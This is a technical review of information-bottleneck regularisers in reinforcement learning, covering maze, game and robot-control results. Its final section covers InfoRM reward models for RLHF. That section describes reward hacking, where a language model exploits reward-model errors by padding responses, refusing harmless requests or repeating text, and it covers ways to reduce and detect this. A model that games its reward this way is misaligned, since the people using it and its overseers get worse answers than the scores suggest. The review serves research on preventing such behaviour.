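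## Can compressing observations help a reinforcement learning agent generalise?

In reinforcement learning, a program called the agent learns by trial and error instead of from labelled examples. Researchers have added bottleneck penalties to agents that play games, cross mazes and control simulated robots. The penalties often helped agents on unfamiliar levels or under changed physics, but many experiments used few training runs, and few compared the penalty with simpler regularisers.

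### States, actions and values

At each step the agent receives an observation, such as the pixels of a game screen, and chooses an action. The environment then moves to a new state and gives the agent a number called the reward. The state is everything about the situation that affects what can happen next. An observation may show only part of the state, or mix it with irrelevant detail. The agent's rule for acting, called the policy π(a|x), gives the probability of each action a for an input x.

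The agent tries to maximise its return, the sum of future rewards with later ones discounted by a factor γ per step:

return = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives after 100 steps adds 0.37 to the return. The value V(x) is the average return from x under the current policy, and Q(x,a) is the average return if the agent takes action a first. The advantage, Q(x,a) − V(x), is positive when action a is better than the policy's average choice.

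A classifier's dataset stays the same during training, but an agent's own policy determines which observations it collects. This makes regularisation harder, because anything that disturbs the policy also changes the data.

### What should the code predict?

The information bottleneck needs a target Y, but reinforcement learning doesn't supply a label. A designer can choose among several targets, and each allows the code to discard different information.

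| Target Y | What the code can lose |
|---|---|
| The best action | differences in value between states that share a best action |
| The value | differences between equally valuable states that need different actions |
| The immediate reward | anything that matters only later |
| The next state | only what nobody could predict, so it also keeps irrelevant detail |

Rakelly, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Which Mutual-Information Representation Learning Objectives are Sufficient for Control?*, worked out which objectives guarantee a usable code. By their definition, a usable code merges two states only if every action has the same optimal Q-value in both. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, can then find the optimal policy from the code alone. If the code merges states that share only a best action, it can still represent the optimal policy, but Q-learning may fail to find it.

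They compared three quantities that earlier methods maximise, with t for the time step, A for the action and k for a number of steps:

forward information: I(Zₜ₊₁; Zₜ, Aₜ)

state-only information: I(Zₜ₊ₖ; Zₜ)

inverse information: I(Aₜ; Zₜ₊ₖ | Zₜ)

Maximising forward information gives a sufficient code for every reward that depends on the state. The other two objectives can fail to do so. The counterexample for state-only information has four states. Depending on the action, states 0 and 3 each lead to state 1 or 2, and states 1 and 2 each lead back to state 0 or 3. The action that leads from state 0 to state 2 leads from state 3 to state 1. Only state 2 gives a reward.

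Suppose an agent acts at random and visits the four states equally often. If the code keeps all four apart, the next code has 2 bits of entropy, and 1 bit remains uncertain once the current code is known, so the state-only information is 1 bit. If the code merges states 0 and 3, these fall to 1.5 and 0.5 bits, and the information is still 1 bit. The objective therefore scores both codes equally, although the agent needs a different action in states 0 and 3 to reach the reward. The best policy that Rakelly and colleagues could compute from the merged code earned 0.5, compared with 1.0 when the states were separate. Forward information does distinguish the codes because it includes the action, and is 2 bits for the separate code and 1 bit for the merged one.

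Inverse information fails because it rewards a code only for information that helps identify the agent's actions. A self-driving car does not control the colour of a traffic light, so its code could leave the colour out. Requiring the code to predict the current reward as well does not solve the problem.

Rakelly and colleagues tested the theory on a video game in which a paddle catches falling fruit. They trained encoders on 50,000 steps of random play, froze them, and then trained agents on the codes. Codes trained on inverse information were poor predictors of the fruit's position, and agents using them learned more slowly and scored lower. In a second version, the paddle had a gripper that needed to be open to catch the fruit. Codes trained on state-only information predicted the gripper's position no better than chance. In both games, agents using codes trained on forward information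 did at least as well as agents that learned directly from the reward. Adding ten randomly coloured circles to the background widened the gaps.

The drawback of forward information is that the code must keep everything that is predictable, whether or not it affects the reward. Rakelly and colleagues conjecture that no smaller code would serve every possible reward. If they are right, an agent can compress further only by specialising in particular tasks.

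### A penalty inside the agent

The most common design puts a VIB encoder inside an actor-critic agent. The actor is the policy, and the critic is a network that estimates values, from which the agent computes advantages. Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. Igl, Ciosek and colleagues (2019), in *Generalization in Reinforcement Learning with Selective Noise Injection and Information Bottleneck*, call their version the information bottleneck actor-critic, or IBAC. Its main loss is

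average of [−advantage × log q(a|z)] + β × average KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)]

plus the critic's squared error, minus a bonus that keeps the policy from settling on one action too early. This is the VIB loss with the action as the label and the advantage as a weight. If an action with probability 0.5 has an advantage of 2, it contributes 1.39 nats to the loss, which training can reduce by making the action more likely.

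Igl and colleagues derive the loss by treating advantage-weighted data as a probability distribution over states and actions. Advantages can be negative, and they average to zero over the policy's own actions, so the weights cannot be normalised and the distribution is only an analogy. The loss still makes sense as an ordinary reinforcement learning objective with a penalty on the rate.

They expected compression to help most at the start of training, when an agent has seen only a few states near its starting point and can easily pick up accidental patterns. A small classification experiment supported this. Each input contained two patterns that identified its class, but only one appeared in the test data. VIB classifiers relied on the shared pattern more than classifiers with dropout or weight decay did, especially with few examples.

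### Why noise spoils the data

A noisy code affects only the loss in a classifier, but in an agent it can also cause a fatal mistake that ends the episode. If noise does this on 1% of steps, only 13% of episodes last 200 steps, and the agent rarely sees what comes later. Noise in the critic also makes the advantage estimates less accurate.

Data reuse adds another problem. Igl and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which updates the policy several times on the same data. PPO weights each action by its current probability divided by its probability when the agent took it. If the code drawn when the agent acted gives an action a probability of 0.4 and the code drawn during the update gives it 0.8, this ratio is 2 even if the network's weights have not changed.

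Their remedy, selective noise injection, uses the mean of the code's distribution instead of a random draw when the agent collects data and when the critic estimates values. The policy's update mixes two gradients:

λ × (gradient with the mean code) + (1 − λ) × (gradient with a sampled code)

At λ = 1, the policy receives no noise, and the KL term effectively becomes a penalty on the squared size of the code. The sampled gradient keeps the regularising effect of noise, while the mean gradient makes training more stable. For IBAC, a λ of 0.5 worked better than 1 on unseen game levels, so the noise provided a benefit that the size penalty alone did not.

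### New layouts and new levels

The first test was a maze called Multiroom, where the agent must open doors and cross up to three rooms to reach a goal. Each episode has a new random layout, so memorising layouts is almost no help. Over 30 random seeds, IBAC with selective noise solved 43% of the two-room layouts and 21% of the three-room ones. The other fully trained agents solved fewer than 3% of the two-room layouts and none of the three-room ones. The best β was 10⁻⁶, the smallest of the four values tried, so an even weaker penalty might have done as well.

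CoinRun, a platform game with computer-generated levels, allows a stricter comparison with simpler methods. Agents trained on 500 levels and then played new levels of the highest difficulty. The previous best agent combined weight decay, batch normalisation and image augmentation, which covered random parts of the screen with coloured rectangles. Igl and colleagues found that this agent did better without batch normalisation. Adding IBAC with selective noise to the simpler agent clearly improved it further, whereas adding dropout made it worse, though each result comes from only three seeds.

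The bottleneck did not replace the simpler methods of augmentation and weight decay. Without them, IBAC agents learned faster at first, but their scores on new levels later fell as they overfitted.

### Changing the physics

Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, changed the environment's physics instead of its appearance. They maximise the return minus β times the rate, and anneal β from zero, starting with a noise-free encoder. Because the agent's actions determine which states it visits, the exact gradient also subtracts the penalty from the reward at each step, which steers the agent away from states that need a detailed code. The published formula adds the penalty instead, which contradicts the objective, so the sign is probably a misprint.

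In the maze experiment, agents trained on three random mazes and then continued training on a fourth. With a bottleneck at β = 0.05, they reached a near-optimal reward about twice as fast as agents without one, while β = 0.0001 gave no benefit. The experiment therefore measures how quickly agents adapt to a new maze.

The most striking result comes from CartPole, where an agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. Training used pole lengths from 0.45 to 0.55 and push forces from 7 to 13. The agent without a bottleneck failed at unfamiliar pole lengths, while the agent with one scored more than 195 out of 200 in all six extreme tests, which combined forces of 80 or 160 with lengths of 1.7, 3.4 or 6.8. The largest force and length tested were each more than 12 times the largest used in training.

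Some of these tests are easier than they look. A stronger push tips the pole faster and a longer pole tips more slowly, so the two changes partly cancel. Force divided by length runs from about 13 to 29 in training, and it is between 12 and 24 in three of the six tests. Lu and colleagues also chose β by evaluating policies as they increased it, apparently on the test conditions themselves. The policy could handle more unseen conditions as β rose from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁵, but the number dropped sharply after that. They averaged each score over 20 episodes but do not state how many agents they trained.

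The gains were smaller on harder tasks. A simulated two-legged cheetah was trained with body densities from 750 to 1,000 and tested at densities from 50 to 2,000. Agents with and without the bottleneck both did worse outside the training range, but the bottleneck helped at most settings, mainly at low densities. With the best β, it earned a simulated humanoid about 30% more reward under unseen changes to mass and joint damping. The paper also claims in its conclusion that the bottleneck has an advantage over dropout and weight penalties, but it only reports comparisons with an agent that has no bottleneck.

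### When the agent must infer the conditions

A robot carrying an unknown load has to infer the load from how its own movements turn out. Gu, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Observations Meet Actions*, call such a hidden condition the context, C. Their encoder reads a short window O of the agent's states and actions and compresses it into a code, and the policy receives the code along with the current state. The context is the bottleneck's target:

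maximise I(C;Z) − βI(O;Z)

The code can be sufficient in two ways. It is observation-sufficient if it keeps all the window's information about the context. It is control-sufficient, in the stronger of that term's two senses, if the optimal Q-values given the code equal those given the true context.

Suppose a one-step task has two equally likely contexts and two actions, where the right action for the context earns 1 and the wrong one earns −1. The observation indicates the true context 90% of the time. A code that copies the observation is observation-sufficient, but the best policy using it earns only 0.8 on average, while an agent that knows the context earns 1. The gap of 0.2 is due to noise in the observation, so no encoder could close it.

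Gu and colleagues also claim that a control-sufficient code is always observation-sufficient, but the proof assumes that contexts with different dynamics have different Q-values. Suppose the context determines only how a lamp in the room flickers. A code that ignores the lamp loses information about the context but changes no Q-value, so it is control-sufficient without being observation-sufficient. The claim therefore holds only if every difference between contexts affects the return. When some differences don't, compression should discard them.

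Their algorithm puts a VIB encoder in front of any off-policy learner (one that can reuse old data). They report that on simulated control tasks with shifting physical parameters, it matched or beat its competitors with fewer samples and kept working far outside the training range.

### Value as the target

Pei and Hou (2019), in *Learning Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, use the return as the target and assume that it has a Gaussian distribution around the critic's estimate. The log-probability of the return is then the critic's negative squared error, so the ordinary critic loss already serves as the prediction term. They sample 32 codes from the encoder for each observation and move them towards codes with better predicted performance, while a repulsive force keeps them apart.

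Pei and Hou compared this method with plain A2C, a basic actor-critic algorithm, and with A2C that had the same noisy encoder but no penalty. The second comparison separates the effect of the penalty from that of the noise. The bottleneck agents learned faster than both in most of the five Atari games, and versions built on PPO also improved. In Ms. Pac-Man, however, the bottleneck agents did worse than plain A2C, which Pei and Hou attribute to discarding too much information. Agents trained and played on the same games, so these results concern learning speed, not generalisation. Pei and Hou do not state how many random seeds they used.

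One of their two penalties also departs from the theory, which requires the same reference for every observation. This penalty takes its Gaussian reference from each observation's own 32 codes, so an encoder can give every observation a distinct code while the penalty stays close to zero. The version with this penalty did worse than the baseline on Space Invaders.

Pei and Hou also tried training directly on a MINE estimate of mutual information, but the encoder collapsed because reducing the information was easier than earning a reward early in training.

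### Discrete codes and distracting backgrounds

Limiting a code to a fixed number of values caps the information it can carry, with no need to estimate that information. *Representation Learning in Deep RL via Discrete Information Bottleneck* (Islam, Zang and colleagues, 2023) first applies a Gaussian bottleneck, then splits the code into groups and replaces each group with the nearest of a fixed number of learned vectors. With 8 groups and 16 vectors per group, for example, the code can carry at most 8 × log₂ 16 = 32 bits.

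The discrete code helped agents explore unfamiliar states. The agents first learned a representation in an empty grid without reward, then moved to spiral and loop mazes, where they covered more of the maze and learned faster than a baseline agent. On 12 simulated control tasks, Islam and colleagues added the bottleneck to Proto-RL, a method that explores without rewards before it learns a task. Proto-RL sometimes did worse after longer exploration, but the version with the bottleneck kept improving.

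They also tested agents that learn from recorded games instead of playing. Each frame had an unrelated photograph attached, which changed only between episodes. They trained the encoder to identify actions from pairs of frames several steps apart, then froze it and trained a network to choose actions. The table gives average scores and standard deviations over five seeds.

| Game | Without the bottleneck | With the bottleneck |
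|---|---|---|
| Pong | 11.4 ± 2.7 | 12.8 ± 2.6 |
| Q*bert | 879 ± 745 | 1,100 ± 898 |
| Breakout | 19.8 ± 3.1 | 41.8 ± 7.3 |
| Seaquest | 915 ± 126 | 1,058 ± 117 |

Only the Breakout gain is large compared with the variation between seeds. The encoder's training objective is a form of inverse information, which suits this test because the agent cannot influence the photograph. The same objective would be harmful if the agent had to watch something it could not control, such as the falling fruit. In another set of recorded control tasks, the bottleneck helped when the background contained distracting images and otherwise made almost no difference.

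Compression can also remove too much. On a task of recognising human activities from video and wearable sensors, applying the discrete code to the combined signal lowered one model's score from 71.8% to 63.2%.

### Copying demonstrations

Behaviour cloning avoids trial and error by training a network to predict an expert's action from each observation. This is supervised learning with the action as Y, which makes it simpler than imitation through a discriminator. *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning* combines features from camera images, the robot's joint positions and sometimes a written instruction. It then penalises a MINE estimate of how much information the next layers keep about these features. The table gives average success rates over three seeds for some of the networks. CortexBench has 14 single tasks, and the LIBERO tests cover 40 tasks with written instructions.

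| Network | Benchmark | No penalty | With penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, trained from scratch | CortexBench | 73.4% | 78.1% |
| VC-1, pretrained and frozen | CortexBench | 57.0% | 59.3% |
| Simple feed-forward network | LIBERO | 16.8% | 25.7% |
| Transformer with a ResNet image encoder | LIBERO | 48.4% | 52.6% |
| Transformer with a transformer image encoder | LIBERO | 48.2% | 53.8% |

All ten networks tested had a higher average success rate with the penalty. The CortexBench comparison is biased towards the penalty, because the researchers kept the best checkpoint from each run and picked β separately for many tasks. LIBERO uses the final checkpoint, so its gains are more convincing, but they vary a lot between seeds. On one group of LIBERO tasks, the feed-forward network's success rate rose from 16.5% to 27.7%, but with a standard deviation of 12 points. The penalty also helped in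 most tests on a real robot arm, though each task had only ten trials.

The experiments don't show whether compression caused the gains. The penalised layers have no noise, so the penalty may act only by changing the geometry of the codes. The researchers report that the estimated information fell to a quarter on one group of tasks, but they measured it with the same kind of estimator whose output the training had pushed down. They also compared each network only with its unpenalised version, so dropout or a penalty on the size of the codes might have worked just as well.

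## How are goals and behaviour over time compressed in reinforcement learning?

The penalties described so far limit how much information a code keeps about a single observation. Other penalties limit how much an agent's behaviour depends on the current state, the goal of the episode, or everything the agent sees during the episode.

### Information as a cost of acting

Tishby and Polani, in *Information Theory of Decisions and Actions*, treat the information behind a decision as a cost, because organisms and small robots can process only so much. Let π̂(a) be the agent's default policy, meaning how often it takes each action on average over all states. An agent that acts the same way everywhere needs no information about its state S. For any other agent, the average cost of a decision is

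I(S;A) = average over states of KL(π(a|s) ‖ π̂(a))

This is the earlier identity for mutual information, with the state as the input and the action as the code. If each bit costs β units of reward, the best policy is

π(a|s) = π̂(a) × 2^(Q(s,a)/β) / N(s)

where Q counts future rewards minus future information costs and N(s) makes the probabilities sum to 1. The formula has the same shape as the optimal bottleneck encoder. Suppose the default is 50/50 and one action is worth 1 more than the other. At β = 0.5 the agent picks the better action with odds of 4 to 1, and at β = 2 with odds of only 1.4 to 1.

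Entropy-regularised control, a common method that rewards an agent for keeping its actions random, is the case where the default is uniform. With K actions, the KL divergence from a uniform default is log₂ K − H(π), so penalising it is the same as rewarding entropy. A learned default lowers the penalty for habitual actions. An agent with four actions might move forward 90% of the time and take the other three equally often. With a uniform default, the penalty for choosing any action with certainty is 2 bits. With the learned default, it is 0.15 bits for moving forward and 4.9 bits for each other action, an average of 0.63 bits.

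Tishby and Polani compute a broader quantity, information-to-go, which sums the information in both the agent's decisions and the environment's responses over the whole future, using a recursion like the one for Q-values. The environment term compares the distribution of the next state with a uniform distribution over all states. In a maze of 100 cells, a move with a certain outcome therefore adds 6.6 bits, on top of any information from the agent's decision. They left a multi-step measure of decision information alone to later work.

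In Tishby and Polani's maze, the agent loses 1 unit of reward for each step until it reaches the goal. When the penalty on information is high, the agent wanders almost at random and arrives late. As the penalty falls, its routes get shorter. Even when the penalty is almost zero, the method favours the policy that needs the least information among those that are equally fast. Tishby and Polani multiply the reward by β, so a larger β means less compression in their paper.

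*A Unified Bellman Equation for Causal Information and Value* (Tiomkin and Tishby, 2017) derives a similar recursion for the causal information between an agent and its environment. *Use-dependent Biases as Optimal Action under Information Bottleneck* (2024) applies an upper limit on I(S;A) to the control of movement.

### Charging the agent for using its goal

Tasks with different goals often share most of their behaviour. Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019), in *InfoBot*, gave an agent a goal G in each episode and penalised only the goal's influence on its actions:

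maximise average reward − βI(A;G|S)

The default policy here is the agent's policy averaged over goals in a given state, so it can already steer around walls and through doors. The agent incurs a penalty only when its goal makes it act differently from this default.

Averaging over every possible goal is usually impractical, so Goyal and colleagues use a bound. An encoder turns the state and goal into a code Z, and a decoder chooses the action from the state and Z. Once the state is known, the goal can affect the action only through Z, so the data processing inequality gives I(A;G|S) ≤ I(Z;G|S). The usual VIB step then replaces the true distribution of codes with a reference:

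I(Z;G|S) ≤ average KL[p(z|s,g) ‖ r(z)]

They use a standard Gaussian for r(z). As in Lu and colleagues' method, training both lowers this KL term directly and subtracts it from the reward, though here too the published formula has the wrong sign.

In a T-shaped maze, for example, the agent starts at the bottom, and the goal is equally likely to be at the left or right end of the top. Both goals call for moving up the stem, so the KL penalty there is zero. At the junction, the default is 50/50 and the agent must choose one side, so the penalty is 1 bit. Only agents with the right-hand goal enter the right arm, so they can continue without using the goal. The KL term is therefore largest at the junction. Goyal and colleagues call such places decision states. An older definition of useful subgoals, as states that lie on many rewarding routes, would also include every cell in the stem.

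The penalty also helped agents in mazes larger than those used for training. In one task, the agent searches nine connected rooms for an object. After training with small rooms, the penalised agent found the object in 81% of mazes with medium rooms and 61% with large ones, compared with 56% and 36% for an ordinary agent. With the penalty removed (β = 0), the same architecture found it in only 44% and 24%, so the architecture alone does not explain the gain. In another task, agents trained on two rooms and were then tested on ten small ones. The penalised agent solved nearly all of these mazes and the ordinary agent fewer than half. The penalised agent had learned to follow walls, which works in a maze of any size.

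Goyal and colleagues tried five values of β for each maze task and reported the one with the greatest improvement, which favours their method somewhat. The improvements are probably too large to be explained by this selection.

### Turning the cost into a bonus

When rewards are rare, an agent needs some other reason to explore. Decision states are good places to look, because different choices there lead to different parts of the maze. Goyal and colleagues froze a trained encoder and used it to reward a new agent:

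reward + (β/√c(s)) × KL[p(z|s,g) ‖ r(z)]

c(s) is the number of visits to the state, so after 25 visits the bonus is a fifth of its original size. The encoder was trained on mazes with two rooms, and the table gives success rates for new agents in longer mazes.

| Exploration method | Three rooms | Five rooms |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0% | 0% |
| Information gained about the environment (VIME) | 54% | 0% |
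| Visit counts alone | 95% | 0% |
| Errors in predicting the next state | 95% | 54% |
| Decision states | 90% | 85% |

The decision-state bonus draws on earlier experience of similar mazes, while the bonuses it is compared with use no prior experience. The method is designed to reuse experience in this way, but the comparison does not show that it would outperform the others without that advantage.

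The penalty also suits other inputs that an agent could consult only occasionally. Goyal and colleagues applied it to messages between cooperating agents, and the test reward improved from −0.47 without the penalty to −0.38 with it. Four of the InfoBot researchers later proposed the variational bandwidth bottleneck (2020). *Drop-Bottleneck* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2021) describes it as a conditional form of VIB for tasks with privileged inputs, which are valuable but take resources to obtain.

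A goal bottleneck does harm when the goal matters at every step. Suppose the goal is a random string of 20 binary digits and the agent earns a reward of 1 for typing it correctly. The agent needs 1 bit of information about the goal for each digit, or 20 bits in total. At β = 0.1 per bit, the penalty is 2, which exceeds the reward, so the agent does better by ignoring the goal and typing at random. The decision-state bonus would not help either, because every step is a decision.

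### Charging for a whole trajectory

A penalty with a fixed reference is computed for each observation as if the agent had seen nothing before. But an agent that remembers the last bend in a road can roughly predict what comes next. It can also choose to go where less attention is needed. van Dijk and Polani (2011), in *Look-Ahead Relevant Information*, had already studied how a decision now can reduce the information an agent must process later.

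Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine (2021), in *Robust Predictable Control*, limit the information that a whole sequence of codes carries about the whole sequence of states. Their reference is a learned prediction, m(z′|z,a), of the next code from the current code and action. With s′ for the next state, the modified reward is

r + β [log m(z′|z,a) − log p(z′|s′)]

Averaged over codes, the bracket is minus the KL divergence between the encoder's output and the prediction, so the agent is penalised only for what it failed to predict. Training adjusts β, which the paper calls λ, to meet a chosen limit on the number of bits.

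Suppose a car can take one of two roads, and each step gives a reward of −1. The short road takes 6 steps through traffic. At each step the traffic is in one of eight equally likely arrangements, which the driver must identify, so each step requires 3 bits of information. The quiet road takes 10 steps and is predictable except for one surprise worth 1 bit. Ignoring discounting, the short road gives a total reward of −6 and requires 18 bits, while the quiet road gives −10 and requires 1 bit.

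| β, reward per bit | Short road | Quiet road |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | −10 |
| 0.1 | −7.8 | −10.1 |
| 0.5 | −15 | −10.5 |

The agent switches to the quiet road when β passes 4/17, or about 0.24. With a fixed reference, it could choose the short road instead. If the agent also has to tell apart eight equally common kinds of bend on the quiet road, each step there requires 3 bits too, however predictable the bends are. The quiet road then requires 30 bits, so the short road is better at every β.

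Agents in driving simulations behaved much as the example suggests. Agents with a smaller bit budget overtook fewer cars. When they had to stay in one lane, agents used more bits within 15 metres of another car, and the compressed agent stayed more than 30 metres behind the car ahead.

Eysenbach and colleagues compared their agent with earlier bottleneck agents on six simulated control tasks, two of them from images. Their agent did better on almost every task, especially at low bit rates. On a two-legged walker limited to 0.3 bits per observation, it scored 3,562, compared with 1,978 for a VIB agent with memory (a recurrent network) and about 530 for the VIB agents without memory.

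Part of this advantage comes from how information is measured, because a fixed Gaussian reference overstates how much an agent uses. But the predictive reference also helps in practice, because it lets the agent keep useful detail within its information budget.

### Acting with missing or altered observations

An agent that can predict its own codes can keep acting when a sensor fails. Eysenbach and colleagues dropped observations at random and had their agent use its predictions instead. All the methods they compared did about equally well with complete observations, but theirs earned more reward than the others as more observations were dropped.

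They also prove that an agent acting on predictions alone, without any observations, loses at most

R_max × √(C/2)

where R_max is the highest possible return and C is the information used over the whole discounted episode, in nats. This guarantee is weak at realistic rates. With a discount factor of 0.99, 0.3 bits per observation adds up to about 21 nats, and the formula then allows a loss of more than three times R_max. The experiments are better evidence than the theorem.

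On a simulated four-legged robot, compressed agents coped better than an uncompressed one with heavier bodies and lower friction. Attacks on the robot's state flipped over agents that used 3 or more bits, while those that used fewer stayed upright. The attack on observations used only three gradient steps, and stronger attacks had already overturned similar robustness claims for bottleneck classifiers. The paper claims only modest robustness and does not compare its agents with methods designed for it.

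Compression usually lowers the reward on the training task. A particular risk is that the agent ignores information that is rarely needed but vital. Suppose a warning light comes on once in 1,000 steps, and braking is the right response only then. If the default policy brakes 0.1% of the time, braking when the light appears uses about 10 bits. At β = 0.5, the penalty for those bits is 5 units of reward, so the objective favours braking if a crash would lose 50 units but not if it would lose 4.

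Training can fail even when braking is worthwhile, because the compression penalty may merge the light's code with the codes for ordinary steps before the agent has linked the light to crashes. A VIB classifier can collapse early in training in a similar way.

### Novelty without the noisy television

Many exploration methods reward an agent for surprise. *Episodic Curiosity through Reachability* (2018) describes how such an agent can keep earning rewards indefinitely by switching between the unpredictable channels of a television. The paper's method instead compares each observation with a memory of the episode and counts it as new if it would be hard to reach from the observations in that memory.

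Kim, Nam and colleagues (2019), in *Curiosity-Bottleneck*, train a VIB encoder to predict the value of each observation and use its compression term, KL[p(z|x) ‖ r(z)], as a bonus for the agent. Common observations get a small bonus because their codes are close to the reference r(z). Features irrelevant to value also add little, because the compression penalty removes them from the code. A rare observation that matters for the task still gets a large bonus.

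The filter needs rewards to work. Before the agent has found any, the target value is zero everywhere, so the encoder cannot separate useful from useless novelty. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that distractions still attract the agent at this stage. The method therefore struggles most when rewards are very sparse, which is also when an agent most needs a bonus.

The first test of the bonus used images of clothing, with the class label as the target. The images included one rare class and distractions such as boxes of noise. The method scored between 1.8 and 5.0 on how strongly its bonus responded to the rare class relative to the distraction. Random network distillation, which measures how badly one network predicts the output of another, fixed one, scored between 0.5 and 1.7. Removing the KL penalty from the method brought its score below 0.4.

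In a grid world with hidden treasure, noisy boxes appeared whenever the agent stood still or, in another version, when it approached a corner. The bottleneck agent collected more treasure than the other agents, which often stopped moving or stayed near the corners. It also performed best on three Atari games with random boxes added to the screen, but those results come from only two seeds.

Drop-Bottleneck compresses differently. It gives each feature Xᵢ of an observation its own probability pᵢ of being dropped, and the penalty is

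Σ H(Xᵢ)(1 − pᵢ)

A feature with 3 bits of entropy adds 2.7 bits to the penalty if the encoder drops it 10% of the time and 0.3 bits if it drops it 90% of the time. The target is the code of the preceding observation, so the encoder keeps features that link one moment to the next, which random television pictures do not provide. When computing the bonus, the agent uses only features with a drop probability below 0.5, which makes the code noise-free.

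This method gives a high bonus when a network assigns a low probability to the new code being a neighbour of the codes already in the episode's memory, whereas Curiosity-Bottleneck uses the compression term as its novelty signal. The table gives average rewards in mazes with very sparse rewards, from 10 runs in VizDoom and 30 in DMLab. DMLab generates a new maze for each episode. In the "switching" columns, the agent's own actions change a picture on the screen.

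| Exploration method | VizDoom, switching | VizDoom, constant noise | DMLab, switching | DMLab, constant noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 0.00 | 0.00 | 6.3 | 8.7 |
| Prediction error | 0.00 | 0.73 | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| Reachability | 0.19 | 0.79 | 16.8 | 26.0 |
| Same method with VIB | 0.37 | 0.70 | 23.5 | 25.4 |
| Drop-Bottleneck | 0.90 | 1.00 | 28.8 | 29.1 |

Drop-Bottleneck performs best in every column, and switching pictures barely affected its performance. The version with VIB beats reachability under switching but not under constant noise, so the type of bottleneck matters.

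Ignoring whatever is unpredictable can cause an agent to miss useful information. If a door code flashes on a screen at random, it doesn't help predict the previous observation or the next one, so Drop-Bottleneck's objective treats it like a television channel. The agent can still learn to use the code because its policy receives the full observation, but the bonus doesn't encourage it to look for the code.

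## What has the bottleneck done for language models?

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After training a model to predict ordinary text, developers often adjust it with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses to the same prompt, and a second network, the reward model, learns to score the preferred response higher. Reinforcement learning then trains the language model to write responses that score highly. Because the reward model only approximates people's preferences, the language model can learn to exploit its errors, which researchers call reward hacking. For example, if annotators tended to prefer detailed answers, the reward model may reward length itself, and the language model learns to pad its responses. Reward hacking can also lead the model to refuse harmless requests or repeat text. The usual defence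 is a KL penalty, which keeps the language model's token probabilities close to their values before this stage but also limits how much the model can improve.

### A bottleneck in the reward model

Miao, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *InfoRM*, put a VIB encoder inside the reward model. The encoder is a language model that turns a prompt and response x into a Gaussian distribution over codes, and a small decoder g turns the code into a reward. Under the standard model of comparisons, the probability that people prefer response x₁ to x₂ is σ(g(z₁) − g(z₂)), where σ is the logistic function. A reward difference of 1 gives 73%. If people preferred x₁, the loss for the pair is

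−ln σ(g(z₁) − g(z₂)) + β × [KL(p(z|x₁) ‖ r(z)) + KL(p(z|x₂) ‖ r(z))]

The stated objective penalises only I(X;Z|Y), as Fischer's conditional bottleneck does. But the loss uses one Gaussian reference for all responses, so it actually penalises the ordinary VIB rate.

The best setting was β = 0.1 with a 128-dimensional code. A reward model that ignores its input has a loss of ln 2, or 0.69 nats per pair. To beat that at β = 0.1, the two codes together need an average rate below 6.9 nats, or about 5 bits per response. The encoder therefore has to drop nearly everything about a response, and features that do not help predict the preference should go first.

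### When length predicts preference

The objective doesn't separate features that people care about from features that merely correlate with them. Suppose a reward model can learn only which of two responses is longer. By the threshold rule of Wu and colleagues, the exact bottleneck keeps this information only if β is below the squared correlation between length and preference. That threshold is 0.04 if the longer response wins 60% of comparisons and 0.25 if it wins 75%. At β = 0.1, the bottleneck would therefore remove the length bias in the first case but not in the second.

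A real reward model has other features to use, so its code keeps length only if length improves the prediction beyond what those features provide. Length might add nothing if the code captured helpful detail perfectly, but a limited network may keep it as a substitute because it is much easier to compute than helpfulness.

Miao and colleagues found that language models trained against InfoRM wrote much shorter responses than those trained against a standard reward model, on a dozen datasets. This shows that the bias toward long responses had less effect, but not that it was gone. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) measures the bias more directly, as the correlation between reward and response length. The correlation was 0.533 for a standard reward model and 0.468 for a method that targets length, the lowest of the methods compared. The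 correlation should not be zero, since longer answers are sometimes better, but even the method that targets length reduced it only modestly.

The advantage of a bottleneck is that researchers don't have to identify the bias in advance. *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* (2025) lists other ways to correct length bias, including balancing the training data, adding a length penalty, and splitting the reward into a quality part and a length part. Most of these methods handle a single bias that researchers have already identified.

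### Results with InfoRM

Miao and colleagues first ran a simulation in which a large reward model stood in for human annotators, so they could measure the true reward throughout training. In one version, they flipped 25% of the preference labels. With a standard reward model, the learned reward kept rising while the true reward fell, but with InfoRM both kept rising, with or without the flipped labels. Wrong labels had sometimes hurt VIB image classifiers.

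They then trained Vicuna-7B, an open chatbot with 7 billion parameters, on real human comparisons. GPT-4, a larger language model from OpenAI, judged each pair of responses twice, in both orders. On prompts that ask for help, it preferred the InfoRM model's response in 54.5% of comparisons and the standard model's in 12.0%, and called the rest ties. Against a standard reward model with a KL penalty, it preferred InfoRM's response in 49.0% and the competitor's in 19.5%. Miao and colleagues tried several learning rates and penalty strengths for the competitors and reported the settings that did best against InfoRM, so poor tuning probably doesn't explain the gap. InfoRM had a smaller lead over WARM, which averages the weights of several reward models. On AlpacaFarm, a set of general instructions, GPT-4 preferred InfoRM's response in 30.3% of comparisons and WARM's in 29.2%.

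Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, extended the tests to four language models. The InfoRM reward models predicted human preferences about as well as standard ones on data like their training data. On four other benchmarks, InfoRM was more accurate in all 16 comparisons, by 0.4 to 6.2 percentage points. This is what we would expect if the bottleneck removes features that work only on the training data, though many of the gains are small.

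### Hacked responses as outliers

The compressed codes also gave Miao and colleagues a way to detect reward hacking. They asked GPT-4 to flag responses that were over-cautious, off the point or repetitive. In InfoRM's code space, the flagged responses lay far from those the language model wrote before reinforcement learning. In a standard reward model's representation, outliers were often ordinary responses. Their explanation is that a compressed space mostly records features related to preference, so an unusual position in it indicates something unusual about the response's quality.

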